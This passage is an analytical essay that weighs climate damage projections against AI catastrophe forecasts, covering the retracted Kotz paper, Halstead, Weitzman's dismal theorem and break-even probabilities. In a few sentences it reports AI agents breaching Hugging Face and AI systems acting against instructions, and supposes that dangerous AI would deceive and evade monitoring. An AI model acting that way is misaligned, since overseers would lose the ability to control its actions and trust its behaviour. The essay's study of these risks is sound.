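Here ΔC is the change in the climate variable from one year to the next, and each β measures how much a change affects growth after a given delay. With only β₀ in the equation, a change in climate affects growth once, which is a level effect. The later terms show whether the harm continues. Kotz and his co-authors found that it continued for up to eight to ten years after a change in temperature and about four years after a change in rainfall. They then applied these relationships to an ensemble of 21 climate models.

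"The economic commitment of climate change", a 2024 paper in Nature, projected that world income would be 19% lower in 2049 than without climate change, with a likely range of 11 to 29%. That comes to $38 trillion a year, about six times the estimated cost of limiting warming to 2°C. Average incomes would still be higher than today's.

The comparison with the cost of cutting emissions was misleading even before anyone found a mistake in the data. Kotz and his co-authors called the losses "committed" because, until 2049, they were statistically indistinguishable whether emissions were high or low, so cutting emissions would do little to prevent them. The economic case for cuts depends on the losses after 2049, when the high- and low-emissions projections diverge. Kotz and his co-authors warn that the comparison isn't a formal cost-benefit analysis, but the "six times" figure is much easier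 to remember.

The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, built the paper's results into its long-term scenarios. Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* reported that the network had tripled its estimates of the loss, to 15% of world output in 2050 if warming reached 2°C and 30% in 2100 if it reached 3°C.

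Then, in August 2025, Nature published two critiques. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the results depended heavily on Uzbekistan. The paper had projected a 62% loss by 2100 if emissions stayed high, and Eos, a science magazine, reports that leaving out Uzbekistan reduces this to about 23%. *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), published by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where the paper's authors work, traces the problem to the country's figures for 1995 to 1999. These had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from another source, so the data showed a huge jump in output that never happened. A statistical model that uses weather to explain growth can wrongly attribute some of that jump to the weather.

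The other critique came from Christof Schötz, who works partly at PIK himself. He pointed out that neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so 1,600 regions provide much less information than 1,600 independent cases would. According to Retraction Watch, he argued that properly correcting for this made the results statistically insignificant.

A revised version of the paper fixed the Uzbek data, dropped growth figures that straddled two sources, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The estimated loss fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened to 6–31%. Nature judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version. Schötz still wasn't satisfied, because regions much further apart can belong to the same economic zone. The NGFS (2025) told users to bear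 the retraction in mind and promised an updated method for its next scenarios, due at the end of 2026.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the estimate is valid. Pielke (2025), in *Too Big to Fail*, calls the paper and its use by central banks "fatally flawed". EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* replies that the institute's own projections, which use different data, give losses of the same order of magnitude. This eases the concern about Uzbekistan's data more than the concern about the general approach, since two studies can use different data and still share an assumption about how long harm lasts. The institute also mentions a critique published by the Bank Policy Institute, which argues that adding up the delayed effects over so many years probably exaggerated the damage.

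Recent papers challenge estimates of climate damage from both directions. Pielke (2026), in *A $28 Trillion Mistake*, alleges major errors in two papers that estimate losses from extreme heat, one of which attributes those losses to individual fossil fuel companies. In the same month, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages*, found that the usual method understates the harm to economic growth because it ignores differences in warming between seasons. Accounting for those differences raises estimated mid-century damage by about 16%.

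The Kotz episode is a good reason to distrust any single figure for economic damage, but it does little to undermine projections of warming, because the two critiques in Nature were about economic data and statistics, not the 21 climate models.

### Halstead's case that civilisation will survive

Halstead estimates that current policy will most likely lead to around 2.7°C of warming, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and well below a 1% chance of 6°C. Burning all the recoverable fossil fuels would probably cause about 7°C, but he finds it hard to describe a plausible future in which that happens, because it would require big advances in coal mining and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy.

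Halstead then looks for a way that warming could kill everyone directly. The most plausible is a runaway greenhouse effect. In the models he cites, this would need carbon dioxide above 3,000 parts per million, compared with about 415 when he was writing. He thinks burning all the recoverable fossil fuels couldn't raise it that high. The planet has also been as much as 17°C hotter in the distant past without losing all life. Halstead built several models of the direct risk of extinction and struggled to get an estimate above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

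Halstead argues against the prospect of economic collapse by comparing climate damage with economic growth. Economists expect income per person to rise by several hundred percent this century. If it quadruples and climate change reduces it by 5%, people end up 3.8 times as rich as today. Even a 25% loss leaves them three times as rich. These are averages, though, and he expects some poor countries to end up worse off than they are now.

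The remaining routes are indirect, such as war. Halstead thinks the most likely sequence is that warming damages farming in poor countries, which contributes to civil conflict, which then draws in other states. He doubts that this would have much influence on a war between the United States and China or Russia. His best guess for the indirect risk of an existential catastrophe is again about 1 in 100,000, and he struggles to get his estimate above 1 in 1,000. He admits that some of the inputs have almost no research behind them.

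### What the damage models leave out

The main objection to this case is that most economic models of climate damage don't include war or mass migration, which are the most likely causes of societal collapse. A model that excludes a process can't show that the process is unlikely. One climate scientist compares relying on such models to trusting that an asteroid will miss Earth because it missed in a simulation that didn't allow impacts.

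The objection matters because warming of 3°C is much more likely than warming of 6°C. Suppose there is a 1% chance of exceeding 6°C, which would certainly cause a collapse, and a 50% chance of exceeding 3°C. If 3°C cannot cause a collapse, the risk of collapse is 1%. If there is a 2% chance that 3°C would cause one, the risk roughly doubles, because 2% of 50% is another 1%. This added risk would remain even if climate scientists measured climate sensitivity perfectly, because it comes from uncertainty about how people would respond to warming.

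Halstead's defenders reply that if warming reduces food supplies and incomes only slightly, it shouldn't set off a cascade of disasters such as huge migrations or wars. The critics answer that the predicted effects may be small because the models leave out ways they could grow. *Existential Change*, for example, argues that 3°C of warming could be manageable in a rich, cooperative world but catastrophic in one already full of conflict and mistrust.

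Academics had a related argument in the same year as Halstead's report. Kemp, Xu and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* (2022) that researchers had neglected catastrophic outcomes, including the collapse of society. In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie agreed that such outcomes deserve study but thought that research and public debate already overemphasised them, partly through very high emissions scenarios. Kemp and colleagues answered that counting high-emissions scenarios is a bad way to measure research on catastrophe. They seem right, because researchers can assume extreme warming without examining whether governments would fall.

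The objection makes 1 in 100,000 look overconfident, though it doesn't show that collapse is likely. If there is a 1% chance that Halstead's analysis has missed something important, and a 1% risk of catastrophe if it has, that alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, ten times his best guess for the indirect risk.

### Why someone might rank AI higher

Even 1 in 10,000 is far below most estimates for AI. Halstead cites a survey of AI researchers whose median answers implied about a 4% chance of extinction from AI this century. If 3°C of warming has a 50% chance of happening, climate change would match that risk only if such warming had about an 8% chance of permanently destroying civilisation. The damage models can't strictly rule this out, but it's hard to find positive evidence for it.

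The speed of AI progress is another reason to put AI first. Science Media Center Germany notes that faster climate change costs more because people have to replace roads and buildings before they wear out. Institutions also have more trouble adapting when technology changes faster. The world has warmed by roughly a degree since 1980, while the length of time AI agents can work on their own has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would double eight times during the five years it might take to pass a law.

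People also point to measurable trends in AI. Climate science has had such trends for longer, with a continuous record of carbon dioxide in the air since the 1950s. AI trends provide quicker feedback, because a forecast of next year's capabilities can be checked next year. However, they cover only capabilities, an early step in the chain of events that could lead to harm.

The most important reason may be that AI risk is nearer, which also gives an odd argument for discounting climate projections. Forecasters quoted in Halstead's report expected AI to outperform people at all relevant tasks by about 2042, while much of the climate damage that emissions cuts could prevent comes after 2050. Climate policy won't have mattered much if people lose control of AI before then, and if they keep control, very capable AI might make it cheap to remove carbon dioxide from the air.

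But this argument works only if the AI arrives on time. If it doesn't, and nobody removes the extra carbon dioxide, the atmospheric level will take hundreds of thousands of years to return to normal. Anyone who relaxes climate policy for this reason is relying on an AI forecast that is much less tested than the warming projections.

A better argument is that AI risk is more neglected than climate change. By Halstead's figures, philanthropists in 2022 were spending around $10 billion a year on climate change and society as a whole about $1 trillion, while the other global catastrophic risks received far less. An extra dollar or researcher may therefore do more good in AI safety even if climate change is just as bad. This argument doesn't require doubting climate projections, but it weakens as money and attention move to AI.

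### "Merchants of Certainty"

Some writers who accept the science think climate advocates have hurt their cause by overstating their case. "Merchants of Certainty", an essay in Asterisk, takes its title from *Merchants of Doubt*, a 2010 book by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway about industry campaigns to exaggerate scientific uncertainty. The essay argues that nobody knows exactly how dangerous 3 or 4°C of warming would be, and that this uncertainty was always reason enough to cut emissions and prepare.

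When harm rises faster than warming, uncertainty about the warming makes the expected harm larger. Suppose damage rises with the square of warming, as it roughly does in many economic models. If warming is sure to be 3°C, the damage is 9 units. If it is equally likely to be 2°C or 4°C, the average warming is still 3°C, but the damage is either 4 or 16 units, which averages 10.

According to the essay, advocates replaced this argument with thresholds and firm claims about present-day disasters. The 2°C target began in 1975 as a thought experiment by Nordhaus, who later developed the DICE model, and the climate does not suddenly change at that temperature. In 2018, The Guardian reported that the world had 12 years to limit "climate change catastrophe", but the IPCC had given a rough deadline for staying below 1.5°C.

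The essay also objects to studies that link single disasters to climate change. One found that warming had made an Indian heatwave 30 times more likely but only about one degree hotter. Both figures can be correct. If the temperature of the year's hottest spell follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one degree, a one-degree shift turns a once-in-2,300-years heatwave into a once-in-100-years one, making it 23 times as likely. But readers who see only the 30-fold figure will probably imagine a much bigger change in temperature.

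The evidence that all this did harm is weaker. The essay points to rising emissions, governments abandoning their commitments and signs of falling trust in scientists. But it also says confidence has fallen in institutions of every kind, and gives the 1.5°C target part of the credit for large American investments in clean energy. It can't show how a more candid campaign would have done.

Its main principle applies equally to AI and the climate. If uncertainty about how bad 4°C of warming would be doesn't excuse inaction, neither does uncertainty about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

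### Whether the position is coherent

A person who rejects climate damage models as unvalidated, but believes in a 10% chance of AI catastrophe, has to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to the AI estimate. Damage models have been wrong, sometimes badly, but outsiders could find the error in one model's Uzbek figures because the data were available to check. Most estimates of AI catastrophe don't come with a dataset that outsiders could check in this way.

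People who hold this view might reply that their concern about AI rests on an argument about capable systems with the wrong goals, and on incidents such as the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by AI agents, rather than on a forecasting model. That's reasonable, but climate policy doesn't need a model of economic damage either. A city, for example, can decide to build a sea wall without knowing how warming will affect world GDP.

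A better reply, and roughly Halstead's position, is that the evidence puts some limit on how much damage climate change could do but no comparable limit on harm from AI. This argument relies on the climate evidence, including at least some of the damage studies, so someone who thinks those studies are worthless can't make it. It also has to treat gaps in the evidence the same way for both risks. If we can't rule out catastrophe from AI because we know too little about it, we also can't rule out catastrophe from climate change while we don't know how governments would behave at 3°C of warming.

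One problem with Halstead's comparison is that he calculated the climate risk himself, step by step, but took the AI risk from a survey. The survey's 4% is 4,000 times his 1 in 100,000, and some of that gap may come from the difference in method. A survey of climate scientists might well put the risk of collapse above 1 in 100,000, and a step-by-step calculation for AI could come out well below 4%. If both risks were estimated the same way, AI could still rank higher, but probably not by a factor of thousands.

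## The case for giving both the same answer

Someone who treats climate projections and AI risk forecasts alike doesn't have to explain a difference between them, but still has to decide whether to act on both or discount both. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who wrote *The End of Nature* in 1989, signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. He said the world's failure to heed early climate warnings was a reason to think AI through. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom Are Now Selling You* counts his signature against both causes, arguing that the same people keep finding new apocalypses.

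*Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?* (Chatonsky, 2026) makes a fuller case for acting on both. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies, wants governments to treat climate change as an "urgent certainty" and AI as a "high-stakes prevention bet". He accepts that the probability of losing control of AI is more uncertain, and the mechanism more contested, than they are for climate change. But he thinks the loss could come sooner than the worst of climate change and be harder to reverse. He also thinks nobody can yet verify whether a highly capable system has the aims its developers intended. He puts the burden of proof on people who say everything is fine, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor put it on people who want to restrict others' freedom, but neither rule determines how much a government should spend.

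### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

Tyler Cowen draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he argues that nobody foresaw the long-run effects of the printing press or fossil fuels, and that nobody can foresee those of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that any specific scenario, including extinction, is pretty unlikely. He also thinks that long arguments about the future make people too pessimistic, because it's easier to describe destruction than to see how a changed society would function. He advises us to "take the plunge", though he supports work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) and has funded some of it.

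The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Cowen in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that nobody has any idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and tested each one against the imaginary case of a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

Perhaps Cowen means that very few things wipe out humanity, so the estimate should stay low without strong evidence. But there is no base rate for alien starships, and there are too many for AI. Someone can cite a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, none of which killed everyone, and get a risk of about 0%. Someone else can cite about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor and get a risk of about 100%.

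Thinking of more possible outcomes doesn't make the alien ship any safer. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, but extinction doesn't get a 1% chance just because it is one of a hundred possibilities. Alexander also rejects the idea that a claim without proof should get a probability of zero. Early in the COVID pandemic, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it did.

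Alexander puts the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and complains that Cowen calls the risk "distant" without giving a number. But Alexander's own rule of assigning 50% under total uncertainty doesn't work either. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't all have a 50% chance, so the answer depends on which statement a person starts with, much as it does when someone counts scenarios.

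Cowen's essay contains a better argument, which Alexander mostly passes over. Cowen thinks the unusually calm decades that Americans have lived through are ending anyway, so keeping things as they are isn't an option. He adds that AI could help with other existential risks, and that China may take the lead if the United States waits. It is reasonable to compare two uncertain futures this way, but the comparison relies on forecasts that AI's benefits will "considerably outweigh" its harms, that China would catch up, and that international cooperation won't happen. If radical uncertainty undermines forecasts of extinction, it undermines these forecasts too.

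Cowen's fossil fuel example raises a similar problem. Nobody in 1800 could have predicted what coal would do, and burning it brought huge benefits, but neither fact is a reason to ignore warming now. Cowen would presumably agree, since he credits climate science with testable models. His real objection to AI risk forecasts must be that they lack such a model, rather than that the long run is uncertain, because that uncertainty affects climate change as well.

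### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about a catastrophe can be a reason to do more. His paper *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) presents a result he named the dismal theorem.

When Weitzman was writing, the IPCC's likely range for climate sensitivity was 2 to 4.5°C, but it couldn't exclude much higher values. From 22 studies, he estimated a 5% chance that sensitivity was above 7°C and a 1% chance that it was above 10°C. He then allowed for greenhouse gases that warming itself would release, such as those from thawing permafrost. Sensitivity equals 1.2/(1 − g), where g is the strength of the feedbacks that amplify warming, so when g is close to 1, a small increase in g raises sensitivity a lot. Adding 0.067 to g turns 7°C into 11.5°C, and 10°C into almost 23°C. Weitzman rounded these results to a 5%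 chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C over roughly two centuries, and called the figures "unbelievably crude".

The theorem doesn't depend on those figures. In a simple case, it works like this:

- Suppose the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve. If economists know how wide the curve is, extreme losses are very rare. The chance of a loss at least five standard deviations from the average is about 1 in 3.5 million.
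- In practice, they have to estimate the width from limited data, and the true width may be larger than it looks. Allowing for this gives a curve with a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes are much more likely. With ten observations, the chance of a loss at least five estimated standard deviations from the average is about 1 in 3,700.
- An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. A common formula for its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable.
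- To find the expected value of an extra unit in the future, multiply its value at each level of consumption by the probability of that level, and add up the results. As a formula, this is ∫e^(−ηy)f(y)dy, where y is the logarithm of consumption and f(y) is its probability density.
- Far out in the fat tail, going from 10 halvings of consumption to 20 makes the density about 2,000 times smaller but the value about a million times larger. Going from 20 to 40 makes the density about 2,000 times smaller again, but the value about a trillion times larger. The total therefore grows without limit.

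More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount removes the problem. If η is above 1, the expected loss has no bound either.

Weitzman kept the price society should pay finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He based this minimum on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. The answer then depends heavily on the value society places on its survival. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and η is 2. If society values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption, Weitzman calculates that it should give up as much as 83% of consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times, his rough figure for an individual life, the same formula gives 33%.

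Weitzman's general conclusion is that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme disaster, the harder the disaster is to ignore. This is almost the reverse of the safe uncertainty fallacy. His conclusion applies only where nothing known in advance limits the damage. Weitzman thought this was true of the climate because he saw huge uncertainty at every step from emissions to their effects on human welfare.

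### Nordhaus's reply, and what carries over to AI

Nordhaus, who developed DICE, thought the Dismal Theorem held only under very special conditions. His *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) argues that many uncertain situations don't meet them, and a later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), examines the conditions one by one.

Weitzman's original formula depends partly on treating the loss from zero consumption as infinite. It implies that people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however unlikely the impact is, even if the probability is one in 10 to the power of a million. Nordhaus would treat extinction as extremely bad but not infinitely bad. The same reply applies to AI, because it concerns how to value extinction, whatever the cause.

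Another condition is a very fat tail. Nordhaus thinks Weitzman exaggerated the climate tail by averaging the upper limits of separate studies, when combining their evidence should have narrowed the range. He also proposes a ceiling on climate sensitivity, using 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice. Carbon dioxide and temperature rose and fell together over that period, and their correlation implies about 11°C of warming per doubling of carbon dioxide. This is an overestimate, because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so Nordhaus would rule out anything much above 12°C.

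AI has no equivalent of the ice record to limit estimates of how dangerous a system could be. But human extinction from AI is a yes-or-no event. If the loss is finite, the main uncertainty is how likely extinction is, so Weitzman's argument about the unknown width of a bell curve doesn't fit this case very well.

Nordhaus also studied economic disasters in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1.1% of his observations, but he calculated that the tail was still thin enough to keep the expected value finite unless risk aversion was at least 4, twice Weitzman's figure. The tail looked fatter for declines of more than 70%, where the most extreme data all came from Liberia. This evidence is only mildly reassuring for either risk, because during each disaster the rest of the world could still trade and send aid.

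The reply that matters most for AI is that the theorem does not model any policies. If nobody can stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much a government spends on asteroid defence, however bad they would be. Similarly, a high risk from AI justifies a costly precaution only if the precaution reduces that risk.

Extreme outcomes can matter a lot even when expected values are finite. Cai describes a climate-economy model that keeps them finite by limiting the size of its economic shocks. When researchers added five interacting tipping points to a version of this model, the initial social cost of carbon (the damage from an extra tonne of emissions) rose nearly eightfold. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the theorem's particular form.

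Weitzman didn't apply his ideas about catastrophic risk to AI very consistently. His 2009 paper lists "runaway computer systems" among the possible catastrophes but ranks climate change as the most worrying, partly on intuition. In *How does climate stack up against other worst case scenarios*, Wagner and Weitzman (2015) put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about 10%, but call the chance of a robot takeover "very, very small" and note that it hasn't happened before. Under the dismal theorem, though, lack of experience makes the tail of the probability distribution fatter. Their climate figure also looks high today, because the IPCC has since lowered the top of its likely range for climate sensitivity. Nordhaus, the more sceptical of the two economists, ended his draft by listing "robotic enslavement" among the unlikely events that deserve attention.

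### The break-even probability

A government deciding on a precaution can use a simpler calculation. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the precaution and e the share of the risk that the precaution removes. It lowers the expected loss by p × e × L, so it is worth taking if that is more than C. In other words:

p > C/(e·L)

The right-hand side is the break-even probability, above which the precaution is worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk of a 1,000-unit loss. The break-even probability is then 1/(0.1 × 1,000), or 1%.

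In the 2022 forecasting tournament mentioned earlier, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) and 3% among AI experts. The precaution costs 1 unit and saves 0.38 units at the lower estimate or 3 units at the higher one, so the two groups could use the same rule and reach different decisions. If the precaution removed 30% of the risk for the same cost, the break-even probability would be 0.33%, and both groups should support it. If it removed only 2%, the break-even probability would be 5%, and both should oppose it.

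A government can weigh both groups' forecasts instead of choosing between them. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a homeowner with two advisers. The homeowner is 60% confident in the one who puts the risk of a fire at 1 in 10,000, and 40% confident in the one who puts it at 1 in 1,000. Insurance costs $200 and is worth $500,000 if the house burns down. On the more credible adviser's figure, the policy is worth only $50. Weighting both figures makes it worth $230, so the homeowner should buy it. If a government gives the superforecasters 60% weight and the AI experts 40%, its estimate of the risk from AI is about 1.4%, which is above the 1% break-even point. The estimate stays above that point as long as the experts get more than about 24% of the weight.

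The same formula applies to climate policy, where e is easier to estimate than for AI. Uncertainty about e doesn't always change the decision. If the precaution is equally likely to remove 20% of the risk or none of it, the average is still 10% and the break-even probability is still 1%. But a trial could be valuable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.6% should decline the precaution at first, because it would save only 0.6 units on average. If a trial then showed that the precaution worked, it would save 1.2 units and be worth buying.

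The average is misleading if the precaution tends to fail when the danger is greatest. For example, monitoring might catch clumsy AI systems but miss very capable ones. Suppose two cases are equally likely. In one, the risk is 2% and monitoring does nothing. In the other, the risk is 0.1% and monitoring removes a fifth of it. Multiplying the average risk by the average effectiveness gives an expected saving of 1.05 units, just enough to justify the cost, but the true expected saving is 0.1 units.

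A precaution can also add risk. If it creates an extra probability r of an equally large loss, the condition becomes:

p > C/(e·L) + r/e

With the original figures, an added risk of 0.1% raises the break-even probability from 1% to 2%. An added risk of 0.2% raises it to 3%, so there is no longer a case for acting even using the AI experts' median. This makes it important to check claims that restrictions on AI would backfire, such as Cowen's about China or Narayanan and Kapoor's about a market with fewer companies. Climate policy has similar problems. Weitzman asked how the extreme risks of warming compare with those of nuclear power and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate).

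The formula assumes that people care only about the average result. Decision rules that limit regret or favor options with acceptable results in most futures can give different answers.

### Pascal's wager

If the loss is large enough, the break-even probability becomes tiny. With a loss of a billion units instead of 1,000, the precaution above would be worth taking at a probability of 1 in 100 million. Almost any story about extinction could then justify almost any sacrifice. Critics compare this to the 17th-century philosopher Blaise Pascal's argument that people should try to believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because heaven would be infinitely good.

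Rendall points out that infinite values don't favour any particular action. Someone who rejects Pascal's wager still has some chance of ending up a believer, and any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. There might also be a jealous god who punishes people for believing in the wrong one. Similarly, high emissions might ruin the planet, but cutting them could conceivably cause a depression, bring militarists to power and lead to nuclear war. If extinction is infinitely bad, both policies therefore have an infinite expected loss. Rendall thinks high emissions are much more likely to cause lasting ruin, but that difference matters only if the badness of extinction is finite, however large.

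Using a finite loss doesn't fully answer the objection, because a billion units is finite too. Rendall therefore wants to reserve extreme caution for a few dangers, including climate change and nuclear war, where people have good reason to think one course of action is riskier than the other. By contrast, television broadcasts might attract aliens who would destroy humanity or aliens who would save it, and there is hardly any evidence either way. AI is somewhere in between. Incidents in which AI systems acted against instructions provide some evidence of the danger, but people still disagree about whether particular restrictions would reduce it.

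Risks of 0.38% and 3% are too high to count as Pascalian probabilities, and both are higher than the risk of fire in Rendall's insurance example. The estimates may be unreliable, but that is a different objection. Anyone who refuses to consider a 3% risk because it is small would also have to ignore the roughly 5% chance of 4°C of warming.

### Probabilities that depend on the description

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes a more technical objection to using p at all. It calls a probability "canonical" if reasonable scientific frameworks converge on it as evidence comes in. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because measurements of orbits bear directly on it. The paper argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not, even for a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power.

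The reasoning uses Bayes' rule, under which the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence under one theory divided by its probability under the other. Suppose one theory predicts catastrophe once AI passes some threshold, and another predicts that people will stay in control. Both predict that nothing terrible will happen before the threshold, so another safe year before then has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and barely changes the odds.

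The starting odds depend on how a person describes the problem. A perfect reasoner of this kind gives more weight to theories that are simpler to state, but which theories are simple depends on the concepts available. A good outcome is easy to describe if people think of advanced AI as risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, while a disaster is easy to describe if they think of it as an incoming asteroid. People who start from these different descriptions may still disagree after seeing the same new evidence. If an AI system finds many unknown security flaws, for example, some may conclude that the system is getting beyond human control, while others expect the warning to prompt governments to act.

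Part of this argument is convincing, but the claim that even a thousand safe years would leave the starting odds unchanged is too strong. Under a theory with a constant 1% annual risk of catastrophe, the probability of a thousand safe years is only about 1 in 23,000, so surviving that long would be strong evidence against the theory. The claim holds only for theories that make the same predictions about everything before the catastrophe, and the mathematical result depends on assuming this. In practice, people who expect a catastrophe often expect more deception and more attempts to evade oversight beforehand, and researchers can look for these.

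If the catastrophe is a permanent loss of humanity's potential, it is also a problem for the argument that no finite observation can confirm the loss, because people might always recover later. Forecasters have to substitute something they can check, and the probability depends on which substitute they choose. Whether humans go extinct by 2100 is a better question because the answer doesn't depend on what happens after 2100.

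People may not need to agree on a single probability to make a decision. If reasonable frameworks give anything from 2% to 20%, the precaution with a 1% break-even point is worth taking under all of them. The dispute matters when the range includes the break-even point, as the range between the tournament medians does. The proposed remedy is to agree in advance on warning signs and what each would mean. This would also help with climate change, where estimates of the chance that 3°C of warming would bring down governments depend heavily on how researchers model society.

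### Discounting both

People who discount both climate projections and AI risk forecasts often start with failed predictions. The Dossier lists warnings of ice-free Arctic summers, drowned coastal cities and hundreds of millions of climate refugees, and objects that demands for government action continued after the predicted dates had passed. It also argues that predictions of mass unemployment from AI can't be proved wrong, because their proponents can count layoffs as confirmation and explain the absence of layoffs by saying that the warnings worked or the disaster is late.

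The Spectator Australia's *AI Armageddon has replaced climate change hysteria* (2026) focuses more on incentives. The columnist contends that warning of catastrophe lets technology founders, academics and failed politicians reinvent themselves as public intellectuals, and that the proposed remedies create more committees, institutes and jobs for the educated people who like these warnings. The columnist also argues that regulation favours established companies that can afford compliance departments, and that worrying about extinction distracts from the threat to civil rights when police and security services use AI.

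The argument about costs is the best of these because it doesn't require guessing at anyone's motives. A higher cost, C, raises the break-even probability for both climate and AI policies. The other arguments are good reasons to trust some experts less, but they don't show what is wrong with the reasoning in either case. For example, motives don't affect temperature records, and companies that sell oil or AI have their own reasons to play down the risks.

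The Dossier's main evidence on AI is about jobs. It cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no economy-wide disruption in the American labour market. That finding is relevant to how quickly employers are replacing people with AI, but not to whether people could correct or stop a highly capable system.

The Spectator Australia column does address particular links in the chain. The columnist doubts that systems based on language models will ever be more than very good at specific tasks. If that is right, the chain fails at the capabilities link, but this claim is also a forecast and needs as much support as the forecasts the column attacks. The columnist also says companies will keep a rogue system from escaping because an escape would destroy their business. Yet OpenAI stayed in business after its agents breached Hugging Face. A company can lose no more than it is worth, while a catastrophe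 would impose far larger losses on everyone else. Economists make the same point about companies that emit carbon dioxide.

Discounting both is easier to defend when the proposed measures are expensive. Someone can reasonably oppose a moratorium on new AI data centres, as The Dossier does, or a rapid ban on fossil fuels because the cost is too high for the risk. But some precautions cost little. Wagner and Weitzman cite an estimate that testing a way to deflect asteroids would take $2–3 billion and ten years of research, and they think the money is obviously worth spending. If the AI precaution above cost 0.01 units instead of 1, its break-even probability would be 0.01%. Rejecting it on expected value would require a reason to think the risk was lower than that, and neither failed climate predictions nor experts' motives provide one.

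## How much tested theory and evidence each rests on

Physicists explained how carbon dioxide warms the planet long before anyone could measure the warming. John Tyndall showed in 1859 that the gas absorbs heat, and in 1896 Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the amount in the atmosphere would warm Earth by 5 or 6°C. His figure was probably too high, but the basic idea was right. No theory like this supports the later steps in AI risk arguments, though we have good data on how fast AI is improving and a growing amount on how often it misbehaves.

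### From carbon dioxide to warming

The ground gives off infrared radiation, and carbon dioxide absorbs part of it. Adding more carbon dioxide makes a difference even at wavelengths where it already absorbs nearly everything, because heat at those wavelengths escapes to space only from high up, where the air is thin. More carbon dioxide raises the height it escapes from into colder air, which radiates less. Earth then takes in more energy than it loses, and warms until the two match again.

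Doubling carbon dioxide reduces the escaping heat by about 3.93 watts per square metre. How much warming follows depends on how Earth responds. The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report (2021) estimates each response in watts per square metre for each degree of warming:

- A warmer planet radiates more heat: −3.22.
- Warmer air holds more water vapour, itself a greenhouse gas, though changes in how temperature falls with height offset part of the effect: +1.30.
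- Melting snow and ice expose darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight: +0.35.
- Clouds change in height, amount and brightness: +0.42.

The total is −1.15, so Earth has to warm by 3.93/1.15, or about 3.4°C, to restore the balance. With only the first response, it would warm by 1.2°C.

The cloud estimate is the weakest part of this calculation. If the effect of clouds is 0.3 higher than estimated, sensitivity rises to 4.6°C, and if it is 0.3 lower, sensitivity falls to 2.7°C. As in Weitzman's feedback formula, an increase in the effect raises sensitivity more than an equal decrease lowers it, so it is hard to rule out high values with process studies alone.

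Thermometer records provide a check that doesn't rely on simulating clouds:

sensitivity = 3.93 × warming so far / (extra heating − heat still flowing into the oceans)

Between the late 19th century and the 2010s, Earth warmed by about 1.03°C. The extra heating over that period was about 2.2 watts per square metre, and Earth was still absorbing 0.6 watts more than it released, with most of that going into the oceans. These figures imply a climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from doubling carbon dioxide, of about 2.5°C. However, air pollution reflects sunlight, and scientists don't know exactly how much greenhouse heating it has offset. If the true extra heating was 1.6 watts, sensitivity is about 4°C. Some ocean regions have also been slow to warm, in a pattern that probably makes this method underestimate long-run warming.

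Ancient climates help test high estimates of climate sensitivity. *Using the past to constrain the future* (Edwards and Crucifix, 2012) reviews ways of combining them with modern measurements. During the last ice age, about 20,000 years ago, lower greenhouse gas levels and larger ice sheets reduced heating by roughly twice the amount that doubling carbon dioxide adds. A sensitivity of 6°C would therefore imply an ice age around 12°C colder than the pre-industrial climate, but most reconstructions show about half that cooling. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (2020) cites two ice-age studies that estimate sensitivity at 2.3 and 3.1°C.

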